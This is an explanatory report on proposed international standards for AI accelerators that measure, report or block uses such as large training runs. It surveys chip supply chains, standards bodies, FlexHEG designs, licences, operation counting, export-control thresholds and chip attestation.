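# International standards for AI chips that enforce limits, and diversity in who makes the chips

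## Background: AI chips, the firms that make them and the bodies that write standards

Companies train and run AI models on AI accelerators, chips built for the large matrix calculations these models require. The chips are expensive and very few companies can make them, so governments have found them easier to control than software. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China. Some researchers want to go further and build the controls into the hardware itself. Constrained AI hardware means chips, with their boards and enclosures, that measure, report or block defined uses of AI, such as training a model with more than an agreed amount of computation or running AI outside an approved country. Firms and governments that distrust one another could rely on such hardware only if they trusted its makers and agreed on what it must do and how to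 test it. Standards bodies ordinarily work out such requirements and tests.

### How an AI chip comes to exist

An AI chip's vendor is the company that designs and sells it, such as Nvidia or AMD. The vendor's engineers describe the chip's logic in a specialised programming language and add ready-made blocks licensed from other firms. Design software then turns the description into a layout, a map of billions of transistors and the wiring between them. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market for that software. Newcomers struggle because the tools have to fit each process node (a generation of manufacturing technology, such as 3 nm, with its own design rules), and manufacturers share new rules early with the toolmakers they already work with.

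The vendor sends the layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan makes the main accelerators of Nvidia and AMD. Samsung and Intel also run advanced plants, and SMIC makes Huawei's chips in China on older equipment. A foundry builds up a chip layer by layer on a silicon wafer, using light to print each pattern. The finest patterns require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A leading plant costs more than almost any other kind of factory. The share of working chips on each wafer rises with practice, so the foundry with the most orders improves fastest and tends to win the next order. Switching foundries is slow because a layout drawn to one foundry's rules needs a long redesign to work at another.

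Accelerators need memory close to the processor, so they use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. The established suppliers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Vendors test a supplier's stacks at length before accepting them, which discourages switching suppliers. A plant then mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC does much of this work itself. Assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta put the packages on boards and the boards into servers, with power, cooling and network connections. Far more companies can compete at this stage.

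The vendors hold their market position partly because of software. Nvidia's customers have written programs with its CUDA tools for nearly two decades, and they would have to adapt those programs to switch to a rival chip, even one of equal speed.

Concentration in chipmaking helps anyone who wants to regulate chips, since a rule that binds a few firms reaches most of the advanced supply. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the period when this is true is getting shorter, and that the most important control mechanisms still need years of research. Concentration also leaves buyers with few alternatives if a plant stops working or someone there tampers with the chips.

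### What it means for hardware to enforce a limit

A law can punish people who break it only if someone finds out. Software can block an action when someone attempts it, but whoever administers the machine can usually remove or replace the software. At the end of 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described a check that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The check uses security functions in the chip, but it was to be an optional update for customers to install, so a smuggler would leave it out.

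Secure boot, which phones have used for years, is an example of enforcement in hardware. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, explains that the manufacturer generates a private and a public cryptographic key and writes the public key into read-only memory on the device. It signs its firmware, the lowest layer of software, with the private key. Every time the device starts, it checks the signature against the stored public key and does not load the firmware if the check fails. Even an owner with physical access to the device and every administrator's password cannot run other firmware without attacking the chip itself or finding a flaw in the check.

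The only limit in this example is that the chip runs nothing but approved code. This becomes a limit on AI when the approved code contains a further rule, such as stopping the chip after an agreed number of calculations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate security chip, the guarantee processor, to apply such rules inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The method has two weaknesses. Whoever holds the signing key can approve firmware without the rule, and engineers cannot easily patch a hardware flaw after manufacture. Ruiloba Portilla therefore recommends keeping the root of trust, the part that all the other checks depend on, as small and simple as possible.

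### What a standard is and who writes it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, uses this definition to distinguish standards from the voluntary guidelines that NIST and other agencies publish. Unlike a guideline, which an agency can write alone, a standard needs agreement among the people it concerns.

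Firms willingly write standards that make products compatible, such as those for railway gauges, because everyone who sells track or trains loses when gauges differ. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, contrast these with standards that protect third parties from harm, which companies typically adopt only under pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion. Standards for AI chips that enforce limits are mostly of the second kind, because a chip that stops at a training limit is worth less to its buyer than one that does not. Part of the work is about compatibility, though, because an inspector's equipment would have to read the signed reports of every vendor's chips.

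At the IEEE, an international association of engineers, a project starts with a project authorisation request, a short document that sets out the title and scope of the proposed standard. According to IEEE's *About the New Standards Committee (NesCom)*, a committee of 12 to 18 members examines whether the proposal lies within the IEEE's field, whether the right technical society is in charge of it and whether interested parties are properly represented, and then advises the Standards Board. After authorisation, a working group made up of either individuals or companies and institutions drafts the text. The draft then goes to a ballot, in which 75 per cent of the voting group must return a vote and 75 per cent of those voting yes or no must approve. The drafters answer the comments and recirculate the changed text. A review committee checks the procedure before the Board gives final approval.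 The letter P before a number, as in P3935, marks a project still under way.

Countries belong to ISO and IEC through their national standards bodies. The two organisations run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, in which subcommittee SC 42 handles AI and SC 27 handles security. Experts must join through a national body, as MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, reminds its members. An idea may first become a preliminary work item. Biometric Update's *Part 4 of global age assurance standard to cover interoperability* reports that an SC 27 plenary recently approved one on how age-checking systems exchange results. National bodies then vote on whether to open a full project, which gets the stage code 20.00 when it is registered. Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 25258* (2024) shows a document on AI inference, the running of trained models, at that stage in August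 2024. An international standard then goes through a working draft, a committee draft and an enquiry draft. All national bodies may vote on the enquiry draft, which passes if at least two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Under this system the United States and China have one vote each. Neither can block a text alone, and neither has to adopt the result. China also prepares its positions at home. SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports that the national AI committee describes China as moving away from foreign chips and testing methods as its own hardware makers grow.

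The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency. Governments and companies work in its study groups, which write texts called Recommendations. Most technical Recommendations are approved if a comment period passes without serious objection.

Consortia move faster because they don't need national votes. TRACE, a format for signed records of what an AI agent ran and under which policies, came from the security company OPAQUE with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), OPAQUE introduced it in June 2026, and the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, had taken over its governance by late August. TRACE reuses formats from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body that writes the internet's protocols. One of these formats is for signed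 statements that a device uses to prove its state. Consortium standards have less standing, however. World Trade Organization rules formally recognise ISO, IEC and ITU, and a government under pressure to accept a common rule can more easily reject a document that a handful of American firms wrote.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Standards bodies have no inspectors and impose no fines. Cihon points out in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) that other institutions enforce their standards through treaties, national mandates and purchasing rules.

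Legislators can name a standard in a law. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that follow European standards written for the Act will be presumed to comply with it. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, says that a standard can show how to meet a legal requirement but cannot extend the law. If no statute caps training runs, a chip standard that includes a cap does not by itself make that cap legally binding.

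Purchasing is often a quicker way to make a standard binding. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, began as agency guidance, and US federal contractors now have to apply it. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) says that contractors may also come to be bound by SP 800-239, a new NIST draft on AI data centres, though NIST calls it voluntary for private firms. Private buyers can set similar requirements by contract. A cloud company that orders hundreds of thousands of chips could demand a certified security module from its vendor, and the vendor would pass the demand on to its suppliers.

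Standards have less force across borders. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages countries to base their regulations on international standards, but Roberts and Ziosi note that it makes broad exceptions where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A government that suspected a back door in a foreign chip could easily invoke these exceptions, and TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about back doors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that adoption limits hardware governance more than feasibility does. It also argues that chipmakers would prefer one multilateral standard to several compliance lines, much as nearly 200 countries came to share civil aviation standards. That argument works only once several large markets demand controls, because until then a chipmaker's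 cheapest option is to have no compliance line.

### What exists in late 2026

None of the active projects that the IEEE lists publicly is about hardware that enforces limits on AI. The October 2026 list from its AI Standards Committee, which gives the scope of each project, covers topics from language model evaluation to poultry farm software. P3395, on safeguards for AI models, mentions malicious use and "rogue" AI, but it concerns how models behave, not chips.

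The project that sounds closest is P3935, which the IEEE authorised on 26 March 2026. IEEE's *Standard for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Accelerator Instruction Set Architecture (ISA)* (2026) defines its scope as the basic operations that an accelerator accepts from software and the interface between the accelerator and its host computer. The scope includes "control instructions", but these direct a program's flow, such as its loops and sequencing. The project emphasises factory and edge devices rather than the data centres where companies train large models. It might still help one day, because counts of calculations are easier to compare across vendors if their chips share a set of instructions.

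P3864, authorised the same day, is closer in substance. According to IEEE's *Standard for Hardware Identity and Asset Governance Modules for Autonomous Devices*, it will specify a physical module that serves as the root of trust for a device's identity and ties the device to its registered owner. Most limits would require a chip that can prove its identity, but the module itself imposes no restrictions. IEEE also authorised P5002 that day, on trustworthy records of energy use in computing centres (IEEE, 2026). Ruiloba Portilla lists power measurement as one way to check declared computation, though its error margins make it suitable only for detecting large violations.

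IEEE's *21-Sep-2026 NesCom Agenda* (2026) lists 88 proposed new projects, including a reference architecture for general-purpose graphics processors, but none on chips that enforce limits. Between June and September, the IEEE (2026) board withdrew P3375, a project on cloud AI chips for computer vision. The IEEE's AI Hardware and Infrastructure Working Group organises webinars and white papers and lists no standards projects.

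ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, published TS 104 033 in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), the standard requires secure boot, isolation between customers who share an accelerator, and logs that resist alteration. Hardware that enforces limits would need these features too. But ETSI's requirements defend the operator and its customers against attackers, whereas a limit on training has to hold against the operator, who has physical access to the servers and can tamper with them.

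Like the IEEE, ISO/IEC has published documents that a standard for limits on AI chips could draw on. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TR 5891:2024* (2024) describes a report on hardware monitoring for security assessment, alongside existing standards for cryptographic modules and for tests against physical attack. None of these sets a limit on AI, and no known ISO/IEC project would do so. The absence of such a project is less certain for ISO/IEC than for the IEEE, because a preliminary item could go unnoticed in any of several committees.

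The ITU has come closest to addressing standards for chips that enforce limits, though only in a discussion. The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* records that in 2025 the non-profit Atlas Computing presented flexible hardware-enabled guarantees as a research concept. Because nobody yet knows which rules will suit future AI, the proposed hardware would accept new rules without the chips being replaced, through a secure channel that several parties control jointly. No ITU standards project is known to have followed.

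The gap exists partly because the technology is immature. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. Those a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering and built-in enforcement, were among the least mature. After 50 interviews with standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi concluded that the established bodies do best with settled problems and should leave leading-edge specifications to newer, faster partners. They studied bias in language models, but their advice seems to apply at least as well to chips.

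The other part is political. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what an international body would have to decide before any such system could start: which chips count as relevant to AI, whether consumer graphics cards are exempt, how to treat clusters of chips without the controls, and what counts as a data centre. The paper leaves these questions open because the answers depend on the aims of the agreement, which a working group of engineers cannot choose by ballot.

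## What the hardware would have to measure or block

Engineers would have to turn any limit governments agreed on into something a chip can measure or block. A circuit can measure quantities such as the number of calculations, the time elapsed or the speed of a link, but it cannot detect danger. For each limit, a working group would have to set a unit of measurement, a permitted error, a rule for what happens when the chip loses its external connection, and which chips the limit covers.

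### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ansari sorts hardware controls by purpose. Monitoring detects what computing power is doing, verification shows that a claim about it is true, and enforcement prevents or penalises a violation. One component can serve all three purposes. For example, a counter that adds up a chip's calculations could be used for monitoring if the owner reads the total and reports it. It could support verification if the chip signs the total with a secret key, so that a foreign inspector can check that nobody altered it. It could enforce a limit if the chip stops when the total reaches that limit.

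Verification does not prevent violations, so it relies on consequences afterwards. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines it as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party", which could cover anything from a model's safety tests to the size of a data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) separates three claims about an exported chip: that it is where it should be, that its user is legitimate, and that nobody uses it for a prohibited purpose. The mechanisms it describes could be in place within about a year. Only the claim about use requires measuring the work the chip does.

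Enforcing limits demands more of the hardware than verifying compliance, according to Petrie and Aarne (2025) in *Part II* of a three-part report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). For verification, it is enough that tampering with many devices would leave traces, but a promise about future use needs a device that disables itself before an attacker can get around the rule. Traces would not deter a government that has decided to break an agreement openly.

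### What exists and what lacks a prototype

Ansari bases the four-step scale on technology readiness levels, which engineers use to grade how close an idea is to a working product. The table groups the 20 mechanisms by rating. Some appear in more than one row because a simple version is ready but a stronger one is not.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records; software that recognises AI training in cooperating clouds; rough power monitoring; trade data analysis; physical inspection; refusal of cloud access; export controls; legal duties to report large training runs |
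| Near term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; chip registries; signed reports from the security features of commercial chips; limits on cluster size through external network equipment; controls on chipmaking supplies |
| Needs research | Plausible, but no working prototype | Operation counters on the chip; signed proof of what a workload did; proof of training; FlexHEG; off-switches; remote disablement; licences that the chip enforces |
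| Speculative | Concept only | Training runs that several parties must unlock jointly; link caps built into chips |

Nearly everything in the top row is outside the chip, in company records, electricity meters and the work of inspectors. Those tools also work best when the people being monitored cooperate. For example, software that recognises AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic was 95 per cent accurate across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

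The ratings reflect published work, so they would not account for a vendor's unpublished prototype. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Some capabilities with low ratings already exist in part. For example, Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and anyone who can change the chip's firmware can access them.

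### A licence that expires

A renewable licence works like a prepaid electricity meter. The chip holds the licence issuer's public key and an allowance that falls as the chip runs. When the allowance gets low, the chip generates a random number, which the owner sends to the issuer. The issuer signs and returns a short message containing that number and a new allowance. The chip checks the signature and adds the new allowance. Each request has a fresh number, so the owner cannot reuse a licence.

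In James Petrie's design, which Ansari describes, thousands of small blocks across the chip each make this check and control a piece of logic that the chip needs. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be larger, because they would need extra circuitry to defend against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

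The standard would first have to set each chip's allowance in either days or operations. Counting days requires a clock that the owner cannot set back, which counting operations avoids, but owners can save up unused operations. An H100 at full speed performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations on 16-bit numbers in 30 days. If the issuer granted that many each month, an owner who left the chip idle for a month could save a month of full-speed computing to use after leaving the agreement. A standard that counted operations would therefore have to cap unused allowance or make it expire.

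Proposals differ on what should happen when no renewal arrives. In Petrie's design, the blocks introduce faults and the chip stops working. In a scheme from RAND, a US research institute, the chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal performance. That is enough to diagnose a failed renewal, but 100,000 such chips would still do the work of 1,000 normal ones. A grace period protects a hospital or a bank that has lost its connection to the issuer, but gives a violator the same extra time. The rate of failed renewals that a standard permits matters just as much to operators. If one renewal in a thousand failed, a data centre with 100,000 chips and monthly licences would lose 100 chips a month. The chips in a large training run work in step, so a single stopped chip can delay thousands of others.

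Petrie and Aarne suggest that a firmware update might add licences to existing accelerators, and that issuers could renew them only after auditors had received evidence of permitted use. Audits would then help enforce limits without new hardware. Like Nvidia's optional location check, though, the update would suit only owners who want to prove their compliance.

### Counting operations

Laws that single out large AI models usually do so by how many operations were used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a fractional part. As Ansari points out, no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check the totals that developers report.

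A counter on each chip could measure the computation that chip performs, but the limit applies to a training run across thousands of chips. Someone has to add up the chips' totals without counting any work twice. Suppose two groups of chips start from the same partly trained model, which has already taken 6 units of computation. Each group adds 1 unit, and they merge their results. The merged model has taken 8 units, but adding the two groups' totals of 7 gives 14 because the 6 shared units are counted twice. A standard would therefore need a signed record that stays with the model and identifies the training history its parts share.

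There are three ways to build the counter. Petrie's blocks could do the counting, which would provide thousands of backups but leave each block exposed on the surface of the chip. A separate guarantee processor in a sealed casing is easier to protect, but an attacker would have to defeat only that one processor. Adapting the existing debugging counters costs least, but Ansari considers it the weakest option against a determined opponent. As a compromise, Ansari proposes using the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and the sealed processor for rules between states.

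At a cap of 10^26 operations, a permitted error of 5 per cent amounts to 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold. The definition of an operation can change the count by more than the counter's error does. A vendor's data sheet gives a theoretical peak speed that real programs rarely approach, so a standard has to specify whether it counts calculations performed or time multiplied by peak speed. No published study has measured how often estimates from electricity use would misclassify other work as AI training.

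Peak speed is still useful for estimating a chip's use when its count is missing. If a chip loses contact, its counter can keep counting and report later. If the chip disappears or comes back with a damaged counter, the safest rule is to assume that it ran at peak speed the whole time it was out of contact. For 1,000 H100s missing for a week, that would add about 6 × 10^23 operations to the owner's account. Honest owners would have a strong reason to keep their chips in contact.

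Even with an exact count of computation, a limit can miss fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model with further training. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation and can add considerable capability. Lowering the limit to cover it would also restrict a great deal of ordinary work. Research that Ansari cites found that a limit low enough to stop attacks with very small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

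### Capping how many chips can be linked

Training a large model on thousands of chips requires them to exchange results constantly. A link cap, which no chip has today, would let a fixed group of chips (a pod) communicate at full speed but would slow their traffic with all other chips. The chips would check one another's identity when they connect, and the network hardware would throttle any chip not on the pod's list. One proposal would limit traffic outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Ansari traces it to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

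The effect of a bandwidth limit depends on whether it applies to each chip or to the whole pod, so a standard would have to specify which. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending one copy takes 33 minutes if a pod of 1,000 chips shares a limit of 1 gigabyte per second, but two seconds if each chip can send part of the copy at that speed.

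Newer training methods make it doubtful that even a strict cap on link speed would stop training. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on groups of machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Its 20 gigabytes of parameters would cross a link running at 1 gigabyte per second in 20 seconds, under 1 per cent of that interval. Nobody has published an analysis of what speed limit would stop frontier training but still allow other scientific computing. Until someone does, a link cap is probably better suited to slowing violators than to stopping them.

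A standard would also have to provide for repairs, because chips fail regularly in large clusters and their replacements have to join the pod. If replacements need outside permission, a pod that loses its connection shrinks as chips fail. If they don't, an operator can add extra chips by claiming they are replacements.

### Chips that run models but cannot practically train them

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing to halt frontier training for about ten years by changing which chips factories make. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described the plan in an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently. The plan assumes that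 the United States and China both want a pause and need to verify each other's compliance. Until the new chips replaced the old ones, inspectors would have to find nearly all the training-capable chips and check that nobody used them for training.

Training adds steps to inference. The chips run the model, compare its output with a target, work backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust the parameters. The backward pass, known as backpropagation, consists largely of the same matrix multiplications as inference, so a designer cannot block training just by leaving out multiplication. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some inference chips are hard to train on because they perform operations in a fixed order and lack those that backpropagation needs. These chips would need further work before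 an agreement could rely on them, and a capable opponent acting in secret is harder to stop than an ordinary customer.

Another option is to build the model into the chip. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a summary of the proposal that Mint carried in English, give the example of chips that fix both the architecture and the weights of an approved model. The architecture is the pattern of calculations, and the weights are the learned parameters. The chip in *Exstill* (2026) has a fixed architecture but loads its weights from outside, so a new model with the same architecture needs a training run but no new chip. A standard that required only "model-specific" chips would admit this chip, which would run an unapproved model as readily as an approved one.

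According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the HC1 chip from Taalas, a Toronto company, has the weights of an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 etched permanently into the silicon. Taalas says it generates about 17,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. The chip still has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour. An operator could improve an adapter without backpropagation by trying many small random changes and keeping the ones that help. This is slow, but a strict standard would still limit the size of adapters or require approval for each one.

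Engineers cannot test for "practically", so the standard would need a number. It could require an inference-only chip to take at least a set number of times as long as a reference accelerator on a given training task. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If inference-only chips were five times slower at training, 500,000 of them could repeat that run in the same time, and a large cloud company might own that many. If they were a hundred times slower, it would take 10 million. The slowdown would also matter less as training methods improve. If those methods became twice as efficient every year, they would cancel out a hundredfold slowdown in under seven years, so the length of the pause depends on how fast they improve. Programmers may also find faster ways to train on a chip after a laboratory has certified it, so the required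 slowdown should include a wide margin.

Unlike the other three limits, etched chips need no renewal, so losing contact doesn't affect them. Chips that check a list of approved models need updates, and whoever writes the list decides which companies can sell AI. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that the developers on the list could become privileged monopolists.

### The FlexHEG design

FlexHEG is the most complete proposed design, because one system could count operations, check licences and control links. Its guarantee processor needs access to the accelerator's workload data, an accurate clock and the ability to restrict the accelerator. The processor checks the workload against a set of rules and can produce signed evidence of the result without revealing the model. A secure enclosure protects the processor's keys. Because the processor runs general-purpose programs, the parties could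 change its rules later.

Petrie and Aarne favour a version they call an interlock, which places the guarantee processor directly on the path that data take into and out of the accelerator. The checks then do not depend on trusting the accelerator's internal workings. One possible location is the network interface controller, the component that connects an accelerator to other machines. A third party might be able to replace it without the accelerator vendor's help. All data would pass through a small extra processor, and how much this would slow the transfer is unknown. Ansari found no published answer.

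Building FlexHEG into an accelerator's chip or board gives the best security but requires the vendor's cooperation. Retrofitting it is faster but makes it easier for an attacker to detach. Firmware and software changes are faster still but rely on whatever protection the chip already has. Petrie and Aarne estimate that vendors would need one to four years to add integrated hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would need a further 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their value for frontier work. If vendors began in December 2026, the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and end between mid-2030 and late 2034. The report's target is large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are now building, and only the quicker, weaker routes could come near that date. Early versions may also have to compromise on security, according to the report.

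The report sets out 25 design goals, but many of them lack the figures a certifying laboratory needs. False alarms should be "infrequent" and the effect on network speed "minimal". If the standard allowed one false shutdown per 10,000 chips a year, for instance, an operator with 100,000 chips would have ten a year. The report does give a rough guide to the cost buyers would accept, which is 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent with high-level backing.

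### Which chips a standard would cover

US export controls already contain a working definition of a covered chip. The Commerce Department set its main thresholds in October 2023, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

The factor of 2 is there because data sheets count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. If a chip handles several number lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

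The H100 can perform about 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers. Doubling that and multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. The chip measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. The rule's top tier covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The H100 is far above both thresholds. A lower tier, treated more lightly, covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. In January 2026 the department also began to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

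The density test is meant to stop vendors from avoiding the main threshold by dividing a large chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia divided the H100 into four separate chips, each would score 3,956, below the main threshold, but the rule would still cover them because their density would be 19.4. If Nvidia divided it into ten, each would score 1,582 and the rule would not cover them. A threshold for each chip therefore does not limit a cluster, although ten small chips are a poor substitute for one large one because linking them takes time and power.

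A treaty would probably need to cover more chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes controlling every chip that could contribute to a violation and having inspectors track each new one from the factory to its installation. That closes the ten-chip loophole but makes it harder to exempt consumer graphics cards, which can also train models when enough are used together. A standard could require registration for a broad class of chips and built-in enforcement only for the most powerful. It would also have to specify what happens to chips that left the factory before it took effect.

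### Training split over many sites

Three US nuclear weapons laboratories have jointly trained language models without moving their restricted data. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports that each site continued training Meta's Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on its own third of a collection of recent scientific papers. The sites communicated over ordinary encrypted connections. The laboratories have since used the system on larger classified machines and proprietary data.

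Limits on individual data centres fail when developers train one model across several sites. Under a cap of 10^26 operations per data centre, three sites could together perform 3 × 10^26 operations on one model. The 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, had this weakness. It required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with links faster than 100 gigabits per second, but counted only machines in a single data centre. Developers can also get around a limit by splitting the work over time. A RAND analysis found that they could have disguised the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22.

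Only a definition that follows the model passes this test. Under it, a run consists of every operation that contributed to the final weights, wherever and whenever it took place, and the signed record described earlier carries the total from site to site. This definition is hard to apply to distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". If the record includes the teacher's computation, the total for any model trained on web pages that contain AI-written text would include an amount that nobody can calculate. If the record excludes it, a teacher trained before the limit took effect can produce strong students that stay under the limit. A workable standard might include the teacher's computation only when the developer generated the output to train the student. No chip can measure that purpose, so the standard would depend on the developer's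 records.

### 8-bit against 16-bit arithmetic

Chips can run faster by calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. The H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. This matters in practice, because the same three-laboratory project used an 8-bit setting in its speed tests on both Nvidia and AMD hardware.

The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic doesn't change a chip's score under the export formula, but it does affect a limit on training. The H100 scores about 15,800 either way, because halving the length of the numbers cancels the doubled speed. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need 117 days to perform 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic and about 58 days in 8-bit. A plain counter would show the same total for both runs. A counter that weights each operation by its number of bits would show half as much for the 8-bit run, so a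 weighted cap would allow twice as many 8-bit operations. The weighted cap is too generous if 8-bit training produces an equally good model, and the plain cap is too harsh if it produces a worse one.

The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second without specifying their bit length. That threshold corresponds to about 101,000 H100s for 16-bit operations and about 50,500 for 8-bit operations. The count also depends on the training method, since developers usually mix lengths within one run. A counter should therefore keep a separate total for each length and for whole-number arithmetic, which a rule about "floating-point" operations would miss. The parties could then agree on how to weight each total and revise the weights without changing the hardware.

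### An inference cluster used for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts. Making the attempts is inference, while adjusting the weights is training in the usual sense and can happen on other machines. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of using more compute for inference depend crucially on whether it serves outside users or is used for training inside the lab. The chips may be doing nearly identical work in both cases.

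Suppose a project takes 10^26 operations and nine tenths of them go into generating attempts. A counter that recognises only backpropagation would record 10^25. If training were banned in a huge inference cluster, a developer could comply and still run most of the project there, using a small set of training-capable chips elsewhere to adjust the weights.

Of the limits above, an approved-model rule blocks this route best. Each adjustment produces new weights, so the inference chips would be running an unapproved model as soon as the first update arrived. Etched weights also block it, except for changes to an adapter. A chip that only lacks backpropagation does not block it, and neither does one like *Exstill*'s that accepts new weights.

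For chips without an approved list, the standard would have to count inference whose output goes into training, which is difficult to check. An inspector could compare the declared work with the chip's full capacity. If the declared work accounts for every operation in a month, no room remains for hidden work. But a developer can falsely declare a million practice attempts from training as answers to customers. The inspector would need evidence of where the answers went, such as signed records from the customers' side, and collecting those would raise serious privacy problems.

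*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained below a legal threshold can perform at the frontier if its operator uses more computation on each answer, for instance by sampling many answers and combining them. A limit on training computation would not affect that model. To cover such models, a standard would also have to meter inference and limit it separately, because a popular service with modest abilities can use more operations in a week than a dangerous model needs for a single task.

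## How a chip proves its identity and its software

A count of operations means little to an inspector who does not know which chip sent it or what software produced it. Engineers already have methods to establish both, because cloud companies need to know that nobody has altered the servers they rent out. An inspector would use these methods against the hardware's owner, and most of them were not designed for that.

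### Identity, authentication, measured boot and attestation

A chip's identity is a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays inside the chip, and the manufacturer signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. To authenticate the chip, an outsider sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its private key, and the outsider checks the signature against the certificate. Any location check, including Nvidia's optional one, must begin with authentication, because an inspector can't use the delay of a reply to locate a chip without knowing which chip replied.

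During a measured boot, before each piece of software starts the next one, it measures it by computing its hash, a short string that changes completely if a single bit of the software changes. It then stores the hash where later software cannot change it. Secure boot refuses to load unapproved software, whereas measured boot only keeps a record. In attestation, the chip signs that record with a key tied to its identity and sends it to an outsider.

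Suppose a vendor releases version 5 of its firmware because version 4 lets owners reset the operation counter. A chip still running version 4 passes authentication because the chip is genuine. It may also pass secure boot because the vendor signed version 4. Attestation reveals the old firmware because the signed hash matches version 4.

Attestation is harder to protect than secure boot because it needs a private key that nobody can read, including the chip's owner. Anyone who extracts the key can forge reports from that chip. Secure boot, as Ruiloba Portilla points out, needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, so it doesn't require the device to hold any secrets.

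### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the issuer of a renewable licence wants to check a chip before granting another month.

1. When the chip starts, code in its read-only memory hashes the first piece of firmware, which hashes the second, and so on.
2. The issuer's server sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the nonce together with the stored hashes and returns the result with its certificates.
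4. The server follows the certificates back to a manufacturer it trusts and checks the chip's signature.
5. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent, which rules out a recording of an earlier reply.
6. It compares the hashes with its reference values, a list of known good hashes, and the issuer then decides whether to renew.

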